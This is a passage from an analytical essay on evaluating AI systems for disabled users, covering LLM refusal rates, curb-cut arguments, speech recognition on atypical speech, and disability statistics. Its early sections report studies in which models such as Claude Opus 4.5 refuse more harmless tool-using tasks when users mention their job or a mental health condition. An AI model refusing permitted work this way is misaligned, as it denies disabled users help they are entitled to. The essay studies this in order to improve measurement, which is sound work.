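*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) comes closest for disability. Yildirim gave eight models 176 multi-step tasks that required software tools, each with a harmful and a harmless version. The prompt contained either the task alone, the task preceded by a few sentences about the user's job and hobbies, or the task preceded by those sentences and "I have a mental health condition." The table shows how often six of the models refused the harmless tasks.

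| Model | Task only | With job and hobbies | With mental health condition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate was 18 percentage points higher when the prompt included both the description and the condition. More than half of that increase came from the job and hobbies, which have nothing to do with disability, and eight points came from the added sentence mentioning mental health. Without the middle column, a reader would attribute the whole increase to that sentence. When Yildirim corrected for having tested eight models, the sentence's effect was not statistically significant for any of them.

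A smaller test on three models used a physical disability and a chronic illness instead, and did not consistently reproduce the pattern. So there is tentative evidence that mentioning a mental health condition makes some models more cautious, but little evidence that mentioning other disabilities does. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

| Evidence | Did disabled people take part? | Did researchers count refusals? |
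|---|---|---|
| Be My AI trial | Yes, thousands of blind and low-vision testers | Not for the descriptions they wanted |
| Toxicity scores for mentions of disability | No | No |
| Ratings of ableist comments | Yes, 130 raters | No |
| Mental health survey and interviews | At least one | Only whether users had ever had one |
| Requests in synthetic speech | No | Yes |
| Tasks with a stated mental health condition | No | Yes |

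The Be My AI trial could have filled this gap. OpenAI and Be My Eyes could have sampled the photographs that showed people and counted how many descriptions left out the face.

### When a lower refusal rate is worse

If OpenAI had let its model identify people, the refusal rate for blind users would have fallen, but other users could have used the model to find people from their photographs. Some of those people would also be disabled, and a disabled woman hiding from a violent former partner has a strong interest in having the model refuse.

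Refusals can also protect the person who makes the request. The woman with PKU needs a meal plan with very little protein, but a similar plan could harm someone with an eating disorder. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for very restrictive diets, 900 for medical reasons and 100 because of an eating disorder. Here are invented results for three models:

| Model's approach | Medical requests refused | Dangerous requests answered | Overall refusal rate |
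|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses most diets that look extreme | 360 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 45% |
| Rarely refuses | 18 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 3.8% |
| Asks about the reason first | 45 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 13.5% |

A developer that wanted the lowest refusal rate would choose the model that gives dangerous plans to 80 people. Reporting results by disability wouldn't prevent this, since everyone in the example might count as disabled. The developer needs to know how often the model refuses a group's harmless requests and how often it complies with that group's harmful ones.

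Asking about the reason gives as much protection as the strictest approach, with an eighth of the wrongful refusals. Real models might do worse, because some people would lie. Still, several people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask a clarifying question before refusing. One professional said clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, asking whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and intends to act.

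In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download. They found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03, where 0 means no relationship). On one set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless ones but complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones. Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal without necessarily giving up protection, but nobody can infer one rate from the other.

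Combining harmless and harmful prompts in one refusal rate can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones, whichever group they concern. If half of the prompts about blind people are harmful, but only a tenth of the prompts about other people are, the model will refuse 45.5% of the prompts about blind people and 9.9% of the others. The difference comes entirely from the mix of prompts in the test. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this by calculating what each group's rate would be with the same mix. Publishing separate rates for harmless and harmful prompts would also solve the problem.

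Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata complied with 8.99% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. But DeepSeek-R1-7B had its highest rate, 0.59%, on prompts about Jewish people, so the pattern is less uniform than their conclusion implies. This study also used prompts about disabled people and did not test whether models protect disabled users.

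Harmful compliance is harder to measure than refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two other models judge every answer. The two models almost always agreed on which answers were refusals, but often disagreed on which were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.11% by one model's judgments and 1.12% by the other's. Anyone reporting such a rate for a small group of disabled users would need to say who judged the answers, and preferably have people check some of them.

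Bias scores can't replace refusal rates either. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that researchers often discard refusals before looking for bias in the answers. In one of the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the refusals were included, a word list for detecting bias showed a smaller gap between the groups, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. The same could happen to disabled people if a model refused them more often.

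Refusals can also be hard to count accurately. In another test, the researchers' program at first missed 20 refusals because the model had typed a curly apostrophe in "can't". With those included, the model refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans, up from 1.15 times. Kashif and colleagues recommend that bias tests report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers.

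### Exceptions for a product or for a person

A developer that wants to lift a refusal only for disabled users could make an exception for a particular product, as OpenAI planned for Be My Eyes. It could instead exempt anyone who tells the chatbot they have a disability.

A product has a known operator that can agree to conditions, such as describing people without naming them. The developer can test the product before allowing the exception, watch for misuse and withdraw its permission. The operator can also add protections, as Be My Eyes did when it warned testers not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions and let them switch to a human volunteer at any time. The blind man with the painkillers could hear what the model read from the packet and then ask a volunteer to check the dose. If the model had refused, he could only have asked the volunteer, and if a chatbot without volunteers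 had refused, he might have had no help.

However, the exception does not help a blind person who prefers another app. Be My Eyes users also depend on the company's agreement with OpenAI. When OpenAI turned off descriptions of people, Be My Eyes could only apologize and negotiate.

An exception for anyone who states a disability would reach more people, and they could keep using the product they already have. But a chatbot usually can't check the statement, and asking for medical proof would be intrusive. If it named strangers in photographs for every user who claimed to be blind, anyone willing to lie could use it to identify them. Disabled users would also have to reveal something private to get ordinary service. Yildirim's results suggest that disclosure might sometimes make a model more cautious.

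The better choice depends on who could be harmed. Describing a laughing man with a gray beard carries little risk, so a developer could allow it for everyone without needing an exception. Identifying strangers puts them at risk, which is a strong reason to limit any exception to products the developer can supervise. A stated disability is most useful when it changes what a good answer contains. If the woman with PKU explains her condition, the model can plan her meals around it and remind her to check the plan with her clinic. Someone with an eating disorder could make the same claim, so the developer would still have to test how the model responds when the claim is false.

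For a product like Be My AI, a developer could report how often the product fails to describe a person when a blind user asks, and how often it names someone it should not. OpenAI's 98% figure covered only the second.

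## Whether improvements made for disabled users reach everyone else

If OpenAI let its models describe the laughing man with the gray beard to anyone who asked, both the blind woman at the wedding and a sighted person labeling old family photographs would benefit. The curb-cut argument depends on such cases being common, because it assumes that fixes made for disabled users help everyone. But a fix can also leave other people unaffected, make things worse for them, or make things worse for a different group of disabled people, and curb cuts have had all of these effects.

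### How many pedestrians use curb cuts

Articles about the curb-cut effect often repeat that nine out of ten pedestrians go out of their way to use a curb cut. Blackwell's essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review attributes the figure to a study at a shopping mall in Sarasota, Florida. The essay quotes the journalist Frank Greve in the next sentence, so the figure probably came from his newspaper article, *Curb ramps liberate Americans with disabilities* (Greve, 2007). That article credits it to Jim Terry, an architect who had studied pedestrians at the mall. Greve doesn't mention how many people Terry watched or how far they went out of their way. If Terry watched only ten people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%.

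A count that Couch made at another store entrance in 1992 is better described. Wolfmbarger and Shehab summarize it in *A Survey of Ramp and Stair Use Among Older Adults*. The entrance was 1.5 meters above a mall floor, and shoppers could take a long, gentle ramp or the stairs on either side of it. About 65% took the ramp. Five of them used wheelchairs and 19 had obvious difficulty walking, but most had no visible impairment. Some may have chosen the ramp because it was in the middle.

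Wolfmbarger and Shehab also surveyed 43 people aged 57 to 95. Of these, 23 usually chose a ramp over stairs when going up, 14 sometimes did, and six rarely or never did. Many found ramps more comfortable and were less afraid of tripping. However, one person with a cane preferred stairs "because I'm more in control", and four had better balance on stairs when going down. The researchers recommended that entrances have both, since replacing stairs with a ramp would make access harder for some older people.

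None of this shows how much people gain. A curb cut saves a pedestrian with free hands one small step, but a wheelchair user may be unable to cross the street without it. People pushing or leaning on something probably gain an amount in between. Popular Science's *Designing spaces with marginalized people in mind makes them better for everyone* says that a few months into Kalamazoo's trial of curb cuts in the 1940s, older people with canes, parents with strollers and children with wagons were benefiting. This account came from Jack Fisher, the veteran who had campaigned for the ramps, but it is easy to believe.

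### What captions do for hearing people

The equivalent claim about captions is that 80% of the people who use them can hear. A widely quoted version comes from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which reported in 2006 that about 7.5 million people used television subtitles and that 6 million of them had no hearing impairment. Unlike the Sarasota figure, this one comes from a public body and has a known total. But it counts someone who occasionally turns on subtitles for a mumbled drama the same as a deaf viewer who needs them for every program, and it doesn't measure how well either of them understands what they watch.

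The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher's 2015 review, *Video Captions Benefit Everyone*, cites more than 100 studies in which captions improved people's comprehension of a video, their attention to it or their memory of it. The benefits were especially clear for deaf people, people watching in a second language, and children and adults learning to read. This is much better evidence of a shared benefit than anything on curb cuts. Still, an average gain across a group of students doesn't mean that every student gained, so the title overstates the findings. For instance, *Working memory in technology-enhanced language learning* describes an experiment in which captions helped language learners more if they had adequate working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

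Hearing viewers who are learning a language may also do best with captions that would fail deaf viewers. *On-Screen Texts in Audiovisual Input for L2 Vocabulary Learning* reviews experiments with keyword captions, which display only selected words, and with captions that add translations. A deaf viewer who got only the keywords would miss most of the dialogue. *Effect of video tutorial delivery method on D/HH students' content comprehension* cites studies in which captions that transcribed the speech improved deaf university students' comprehension, whether the captions were typed live or prepared in advance. A broadcaster that designed its captions to help language learners most could therefore leave deaf viewers unable to follow the program.

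Closed captions also avoid a conflict between viewers who need the text and hearing viewers who find it distracting, because each viewer can turn them off.

### The edge that blind pedestrians lost

Blind residents of Berkeley had relied on the curb to find the street, and the city's first ramps removed it. By 1991, specialists who teach blind people to travel independently were arguing over whether ramps needed a warning surface. Sauerburger, one of these specialists, recalls the dispute in *This Mattered to Me*. Some thought the surfaces were humiliating because they implied that blind people with proper training could not find the edge of a street. Others thought that even the best training would not be enough to find it without a warning surface.

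In *Impact of Curb Ramps on the Safety of Persons Who Are Blind*, Bentzen and Barlow (1995) asked blind people with long canes to approach unfamiliar streets by way of curb ramps. Participants walked up to the corner as they normally would, using any clues along the way. On 39% of 557 approaches, they failed to detect the street and stop before entering it.

Gentle slopes were the hardest to notice. According to a 2006 report for the Federal Highway Administration, *Visual Detection of Detectable Warning Materials by Pedestrians with Visual Impairments*, people in the same study entered the street on 51% of approaches when the ramp had a slope of 1 in 14 or gentler. For wheelchair users, steep slopes are the problem. Wolfmbarger and Shehab cite a 1979 experiment in which all the wheelchair users could climb a 12-meter ramp with a slope of 1 in 20, but only half could climb one of 1 in 12.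 Curb ramps are far shorter, so more wheelchair users would manage the steeper slope there, but changing the slope to help one group still tends to hinder the other.

Tactile paving gives blind pedestrians a new signal without making the ramp steeper. In the United States it consists of flat-topped domes about 5 millimeters high, which people can feel underfoot or with a cane. The National Academies' *Research Roadmap* (2024) reviews experiments in which blind participants stopped in time on about 90% of approaches when the strip was about 60 centimeters deep. People can easily step over a narrower strip.

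The domes can be difficult for people who have trouble walking or use wheelchairs. When the Virginia Transportation Research Council compared five domed surfaces with concrete with exposed gravel, 52 visually impaired people found the domes far easier to detect. Six people with mobility impairments clearly preferred the gravel, and some of them struggled on the domes. But Lee (2007), in *Effects of Detectable Warnings on Individuals with Mobility Impairments*, found that domes did not make ramps less safe for 21 wheelchair users and might even help them. The National Academies' *Tactile Wayfinding in Transportation Settings for Travelers Who Are Blind* (2025) concludes from several more studies that domes of the standard height have minimal effects on effort, slipping and stability. The domes therefore seem to cause little difficulty on average for people with mobility impairments, though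 some of them do struggle.

The conflict is sharper for taller surfaces. The same National Academies report describes a test of raised strips for separating a sidewalk from a bike lane. Most blind participants preferred a strip about 19 millimeters high, but most participants with mobility impairments disliked it, though they could cross it. In an earlier British trial, cyclists judged strips of about that height the least safe of the ten designs they tried.

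Tactile paving, which blind pedestrians needed because of curb cuts, has also helped people who can see. The *Research Roadmap* cites a 1991 study in which warning strips along the edges of transit platforms reduced falls among passengers generally, not only blind ones.

In cold places, curb cuts can also harm people without disabilities. Rebelsky, a professor in Iowa, complains in *Cutting curbs and other thoughts on universal design* (2021) that water collects at the bottom of the ramps and freezes, and describes slipping on one. Rebelsky still thinks cities should build curb cuts, but doesn't think they help everyone.

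### Features with no wider benefit

Many accommodations affect only their intended users. Braille on an elevator button helps people who read braille, and other passengers hardly notice it. Sighted visitors to a website never see the text descriptions that a screen reader announces. Training a chatbot to plan meals for people with PKU would be another example if its answers to other people stayed the same.

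Other accommodations inconvenience people who don't need them. A parking space reserved for disabled drivers doesn't help other drivers, and it makes some of them walk a little farther. It can still be well worth having, since it might add 20 seconds to a healthy driver's walk and save a person with severe arthritis several painful minutes.

People who write about the curb-cut effect rarely mention cases where it did not occur, so their lists of successes cannot show how common the effect is. A fairer count would start with a complete list, such as every setting in a phone's accessibility menu, and record how many people without disabilities use each one and whether it helps them.

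### Adding atypical speech to a general recognizer

Speech recognition allows a more direct test, because researchers can change a system's training data and then measure its errors for different speakers. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) did this at Google in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, using the company's Universal Speech Model. It had been trained to recognize more than 100 languages without any recordings chosen for atypical speech. They repeated the last stage of its training with about 1,150 hours of speech from 1,246 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, ALS and cerebral palsy. That is about 1% of the roughly 100,000 hours already used at that stage.

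The researchers tried several weights, which controlled how often the training drew on the new recordings. They tested the results on 199 other people with atypical speech, who read phrases that did not appear in the training data, and on standard collections of typical speech. These are the word error rates without the new recordings, at the best weight, and at the highest weight:

| Speech in the test | No atypical speech added | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 10 |
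|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly atypical | 10.7% | 7.3% | 15.1% |
| Moderately atypical | 29.5% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| Severely atypical | 48.1% | 31.3% | 42.6% |
| Typical, US English | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Typical, 18 other languages | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| Typical, harder audiobook recordings | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

At the best weight, errors fell by about a third for people with atypical speech. They also fell by 26% in a separate test of 29 people's spontaneous conversation, which is closer to everyday use. Tobin and colleagues call the result a "win-win", but the tests detected no improvement for people with typical speech, whose results just didn't get worse.

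The tests may have missed some gains. A recognizer trained on atypical speech might help typical speakers when they stop to think or when their mouths are numb after a visit to the dentist, but audiobook recordings seldom include such speech. At two lower weights, the error rate on the harder audiobook recordings fell from 4.6% to 4.5%. The researchers interpret this as a possible benefit for noisy speech, but a drop of a tenth of a point in one test is too small to establish that.

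The general model still made more errors for disabled speakers than models adjusted to each speaker's voice. On a smaller set of recordings where the researchers could compare the two, the new training cut the general model's word error rate from 28.8% to 17.5%. Google's personal models, which were older and much smaller, got 11.3% of words wrong. A personal model works well because it fits one person's voice, so it doesn't improve recognition for anyone else.

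### When the training hurts other speakers

The order of training can determine whether other speakers lose. Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025), also mostly at Google, show this in *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*. They taught a small language model, Gemma 2B, to transcribe speech. It was less accurate than existing recognizers, so its error rates matter less than how they changed:

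| Training | Errors on atypical speech | Errors on typical speech |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks only | 70.9% | 17.1% |
| Mixture of 30% atypical speech and 70% audiobooks | 50.4% | 17.2% |
| Mixture, then more of the same kind of training on atypical speech alone | 57.1% | 22.9% |
| Mixture, then reinforcement learning on atypical speech alone | 41.0% | 20.2% |

Training on a mix of typical and atypical speech improved results for people with atypical speech and barely worsened them for everyone else, as in the experiment with the Universal Speech Model. Continuing to train on atypical speech alone made the model worse for both groups. Reinforcement learning that gave higher rewards for transcripts with fewer errors improved results for people with atypical speech by 9.4 percentage points but worsened them for everyone else by 3 points.

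If people with atypical speech spoke 1% of the words, that trade would raise the overall error rate from 17.5% to 20.4%. A developer could keep the benefit without raising other users' error rate by running the adjusted model only for people who choose it, but would then have to maintain two systems.

*Learning to Hear Hesitation* (2026) explains that a speech recognizer can get worse at ordinary speech when developers carelessly train it on a small set of unusual recordings, because the new training overwrites some of what it had learned. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the old and new data together can prevent it, but repeating this for every new set of recordings is slow, and privacy rules often restrict access to recordings of disfluent speech. A large company that already holds all the data can mix it from the start, as Google did, but a small company adapting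 somebody else's recognizer usually can't.

Changes meant to help disabled users can also make speech recognition less accurate for some of them. At the highest weight in Tobin and colleagues' experiment, errors fell for people with severely atypical speech but rose from 10.7% to 15.1% for people with mildly atypical speech. The dispute over ramps likewise concerns a change that helps some disabled people but disadvantages others.

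Benefits can also spread among disabled people. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, 2025) compared two ways of fitting Whisper-type recognizers to a person with dysarthria. Training only on that person's speech gave a word error rate of 37.0% with 256 examples. Training first on the speech of other people with dysarthria, then on that person's, gave 36.4% with 128. Recording half as many phrases is a considerable benefit for someone who finds speaking exhausting, although people with typical speech don't share in it.

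### A repair that reached both groups

OpenAI's November 2023 update to Whisper is probably the best example in AI of a gain shared by disabled users and everyone else. After the update, Koenecke and colleagues found much less invented text in transcripts of speakers with and without aphasia. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper had already failed, and its output varied from one run to the next.

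Even if the update caused most of the improvement, this doesn't show that testing with disabled people led to it. Koenecke and colleagues published their results in 2024, after OpenAI had made the change. The episode does show that one repair can reduce a fault that affects both groups.

### Photographs and refusals

Training an image model on blind people's photographs could plausibly help anyone who takes a blurred picture in a hurry. The comparison that found CLIP less accurate on blind people's images measured the gap between two kinds of photograph, but did not test how closing it would affect sighted users. A developer could test this by measuring a model's accuracy on blind people's photographs, sighted people's careless ones, and carefully framed ones, both before and after the new training. Higher accuracy on the careless photographs would be a curb-cut effect, while lower accuracy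 on the carefully framed ones would mean that the training had made the model worse for sighted users.

For refusals, the closest example is the exception OpenAI planned for Be My Eyes. An exception for one product doesn't affect people who don't use it, but a new rule for all users could also help people without disabilities. OpenAI's 2023 documents contain no results for either approach.

### How much of the curb-cut argument survives

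| Effect on other people | Outside AI | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| They gain | Captions for language learners; warning strips on transit platforms | Less invented text in Whisper's transcripts |
| They are unaffected | Braille on elevator buttons | Google's general recognizer at its best setting |
| They lose | Ice at the bottom of curb cuts; reserved parking | Gemma after reinforcement learning on atypical speech |
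| Another disabled group loses | Blind pedestrians at curb cuts without tactile paving | People with mildly atypical speech at the highest training weight |

The strong form of the argument is that evaluations should report these rates because improvements for disabled users also help other people. There is evidence that captions benefit others, and weaker evidence that curb cuts do. In speech recognition, however, the two experiments designed to help disabled speakers produced no clear gain for anyone else, and the one clear gain came from an update that may have had nothing to do with disabled users. This is too little evidence to justify reporting the rates for the sake of other users. The experiments do weaken the suspicion that helping disabled users must make a product worse for others, because adding a small amount of atypical speech did not measurably worsen recognition for typical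 speakers.

The weak form is that testing with disabled people is a good way to find faults that affect everyone. Whisper's invented text fits this, though testing with disabled people would have made the fault only modestly easier to find. Before the update, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group, so a tester would have needed 175 segments from the first group or 249 from the second to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Dysarthria fits less well. Repairing the faults that made Google's recognizer fail people with atypical speech lowered its error rate on their speech but not on typical speech, which suggests that those faults weren't a major cause of its errors on typical speech. The weak form is therefore true of some faults but not others, and a developer can't always tell which in advance.

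A single figure for disabled users would hide some of these gains and losses. At the highest weight in Google's experiment, a simple average of the mild, moderate and severe error rates fell only from 29.4% to 29.2%.

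## Recording disability, sample sizes and privacy

Google's researchers could see that the highest training weight helped people with severely atypical speech and hurt people with mildly atypical speech, because they knew which group each speaker belonged to. A company that runs a chatbot rarely has such information about its users. To publish rates for disabled users, it would have to decide who counts as disabled and test enough of them to get a stable figure, without exposing anyone's medical history. Prompts written by testers raise no privacy problem, but a stable figure still requires enough of them.

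### Who counts as disabled

A doctor's diagnosis is specific, and a developer could ask for proof of it. But many people never get one, sometimes because they have no access to healthcare. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the example of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which welcomes both people with a diagnosis and people who worked out for themselves that they are autistic.

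Legal definitions of disability also differ. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people with an impairment that affects a major life activity, people who used to have one, and people whom others regard as having one. The US Social Security Administration counts only those who cannot do any substantial paid work because of a condition that will last at least a year or end in death. A deaf lawyer with a full-time job is disabled under the first definition but not the second.

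A developer could instead ask people whether they are disabled. This is easy and respects how they see themselves, but many people with impairments answer no. Aboulafia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment but only 12% identified as a person with a disability. Some of the 64% presumably had conditions too mild for anyone to call a disability. Others may have feared discrimination, felt ashamed, or doubted that they were "disabled enough".

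The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which the United Nations set up in 2001, wrote six questions that avoid the word "disability". The group's *Most Commonly Asked Questions* explains that the word means different things to different people and carries a stigma in some cultures. The questions ask how much difficulty a person has with seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, self-care, and communicating. The possible answers are "no difficulty", "some difficulty", "a lot of difficulty" and "cannot do at all". The group recommends counting as disabled anyone who reports at least "a lot of difficulty" with one of the six activities, but researchers can choose another cut-off, as IPUMS's *User Note* explains for a large American health survey.

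The remaining option is to recruit a panel of disabled people. *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability* (Hall, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 2,175 American adults recruited through more than 70 disability organizations and events and through Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks. A panel still needs a definition of disability to determine who can join. This survey admitted people who said they had a condition, impairment or disability that affected their daily activities or required special equipment.

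### The US census proposal

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey has asked six yes-or-no questions about disability every year since 2008, such as whether a person is deaf or has "serious difficulty hearing". Older versions asked about particular conditions, which did not fit current models of disability, according to the bureau's *How Disability Data are Collected from The American Community Survey*. In October 2023 the bureau proposed switching to a version of the Washington Group's questions, which would have allowed comparisons with other countries and shown how much difficulty people have.

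The bureau had already tried out the new questions in a 2022 field test with 120,000 addresses, in which some households got the old questions and others the new ones. Young (2023), in *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions*, gives the results:

| Share of the population | Current questions | New questions, "a lot of difficulty" or worse | New questions, "some difficulty" or worse |
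|---|---|---|---|
| Any disability | 13.9% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Hearing | 4.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Seeing | 2.6% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Thinking and memory | 5.2% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| Walking | 7.4% | 4.3% | 16.0% |

The bureau planned to use the stricter cut-off for its main figures. Aboulafia and colleagues report that critics warned this would reduce the official number of disabled people by nearly 40%, and the bureau's own test found a drop of 42%. In a joint *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023), opponents estimated that the count would leave out 15 million disabled adults. The bureau received more than 12,000 public comments on its plans for the survey, most of which raised concerns about the disability questions, and it dropped the change in February 2024, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Census Bureau is dropping a controversial proposal to change disability statistics*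 (2024).

The choice of cut-off would also change an AI developer's results. Suppose a voice assistant gets 30% of requests wrong for people who report a lot of difficulty with at least one activity and 6% wrong for people who report only some difficulty. If everyone makes the same number of requests and the shares are those in the table, the error rate for disabled users would be 30% under the stricter cut-off and 12% under the looser one, so two companies with identical products could truthfully publish different figures.

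Neither cut-off is simply correct. Young reports that the new questions performed adequately, and the stricter cut-off deliberately picks out people with more serious difficulties. In the bureau's interviews, a person over 60 who could climb the stairs in six minutes but not in three chose "some difficulty", while a person who had the use of only one limb after a stroke was among those who chose the higher levels. But Hall and colleagues found that the questions overlook many people who consider themselves disabled. Everyone in their analysis had already reported a condition, impairment or disability, so the questions should have identified all of them:

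| Main disability, in the person's own view | Missed by the current census questions | Missed by the new questions, stricter cut-off | Missed by the new questions, looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 19.5% | 43.1% | 4.4% |
| Mental illness | 22.7% | 58.7% | 7.5% |
| Chronic illness | 31.6% | 53.4% | 7.2% |

*Comparative performance of disability measures* (Landes, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the government's National Health Interview Survey. Among people whose vision limited their activities, the current questions identified 91.4% as disabled and the Washington Group's identified 65.5%. Among those limited by depression, anxiety or emotional problems, the shares were 80.3% and 46.1%. Hall and Landes were leading opponents of the census change, as was Swenor, who co-wrote the CDT report, so these studies come from one side of the dispute. However,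 the bureau's own test also found a large drop.

Questions about functioning would probably miss the woman with PKU, who can see, hear, walk and remember well. They can also miss people whose equipment or support works, since someone with a good hearing aid may report no difficulty. For speech recognition, the Washington Group's set has the clear advantage of covering whether people are understood, which the census questions don't.

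Failing to identify some disabled users distorts an error rate less than it distorts a count. Suppose 14% of users are disabled, a system gets 20% of their requests wrong and 5% of everyone else's, and the questions miss 43% of disabled users at random. The error rate for the disabled users identified is still 20%. The rate for the comparison group, which now includes those missed, rises only from 5% to 6%. In practice, though, the people missed are not random. If a developer used the stricter cut-off, its figures would underrepresent people with mental illness, the group for which there is tentative evidence of extra refusals.

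People's answers also change. Hall and colleagues cite research in which more than half of those who answered yes to a census question did not answer yes consistently over time, partly because some difficulties are temporary. A developer that recorded disability only once, at sign-up, would soon have outdated information.

Developers can use national surveys to check whether a test panel resembles the disabled population. That may become harder in the United States, where the government plans to cut the National Health Interview Survey from 490 adult health questions to between 200 and 225 by 2028. Some advocates and researchers fear that the shorter survey could misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users and more than a third of blind or deaf people as not disabled, according to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026).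 Officials expect milder cuts than those in earlier proposals.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses 2% of one group's harmless prompts and 1% of everyone else's. To detect the difference, a tester needs a sample that limits two kinds of mistake. By convention, the test should report a difference that doesn't exist only 5% of the time (5% significance) and should find a real one 80% of the time (80% power). If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of prompts needed from each group is:

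*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.4% | About 11,700 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
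| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 6% and 30% | About 36 |

A developer could therefore detect a large gap, like the one for people with severe dysarthria, with a small test, but would need thousands of prompts to find out whether a model with a very low refusal rate refuses disabled users twice as often as other users.

A result of zero can also mislead. Anthropic reported no refusals on its 300 election prompts. A model that refused 1% of such requests would refuse none of 300 about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). By the usual statistical standard, zero refusals in 300 prompts rules out a rate much above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

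All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, meaning that the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. Ten rewordings of a question about feeding tubes aren't independent, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others. The 2,106 disability questions in AccessEval came from only 234 neutral ones, so they contain less information than 2,106 unrelated questions would.

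### Thirty speakers and 3,000 recordings

The problem is worse in speech tests, because a recognizer that struggles with one sentence from a speaker will probably struggle with the next. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if a speaker's utterances are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if they all give the same result. If *k* speakers record *m* utterances each, the test is worth about this many independent utterances:

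*k* × *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

The best way to improve a speech test is usually to recruit more speakers. With 30 speakers, 100 utterances each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so the 3,000 recordings are equivalent to about 144 independent ones. Telling a 15% error rate from a 10% one takes 680. Recording another 100 utterances from each speaker would raise the equivalent number only to 147, but 3,000 recordings from 300 people, ten each, would be equivalent to 1,071.

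If the correlation were also 0.2 in the 2025 test of commercial systems on dysarthric speech, its 732 recordings from eight people would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. The very high error rates for severe dysarthria would still be clear, but smaller differences between the products might not be detectable.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalyzed 4,282 recordings of just 105 people, which an earlier study had used to compare speech recognizers' errors for Black and white speakers. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, the data suggested that race and gender together had an effect beyond their separate ones. After they averaged the results for each speaker, the margins of error grew substantially and the evidence for that extra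 effect disappeared, though the separate effects remained.

### A hundred and forty-four comparisons

AccessEval has nine categories of disability, and Anthropic reports refusals in 16 policy areas. A developer that wanted a figure for every combination would make 144 comparisons. Even if its model treated everybody alike, about seven would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and journalists could report each one as a real difference.

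The developer could use a stricter threshold, 5% divided by 144, to keep the chance of any false alarm at no more than 5%. But this would raise the sample needed to tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate from about 2,300 prompts to 5,800 for each combination. A large company could afford to run that many prompts, but writing them would be harder, since there may not be 5,800 really different harmless questions about elections and hearing loss. It would be more sensible to test a few combinations chosen in advance, such as self-harm and mental illness, then screen the rest and use fresh prompts to retest any that look bad.

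### Getting more from a small sample

A developer can publish results from a small sample honestly if it puts an interval beside every figure. Three refusals in 150 prompts and 46 in 2,300 are both rates of 2%. But the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 0.7% to 5.7% for the small sample and 1.5% to 2.7% for the large one. Readers also need to know that overlapping wide intervals don't show equal treatment. When Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference in one type of error between groups of hospital patients, they concluded that their samples were too small to tell.

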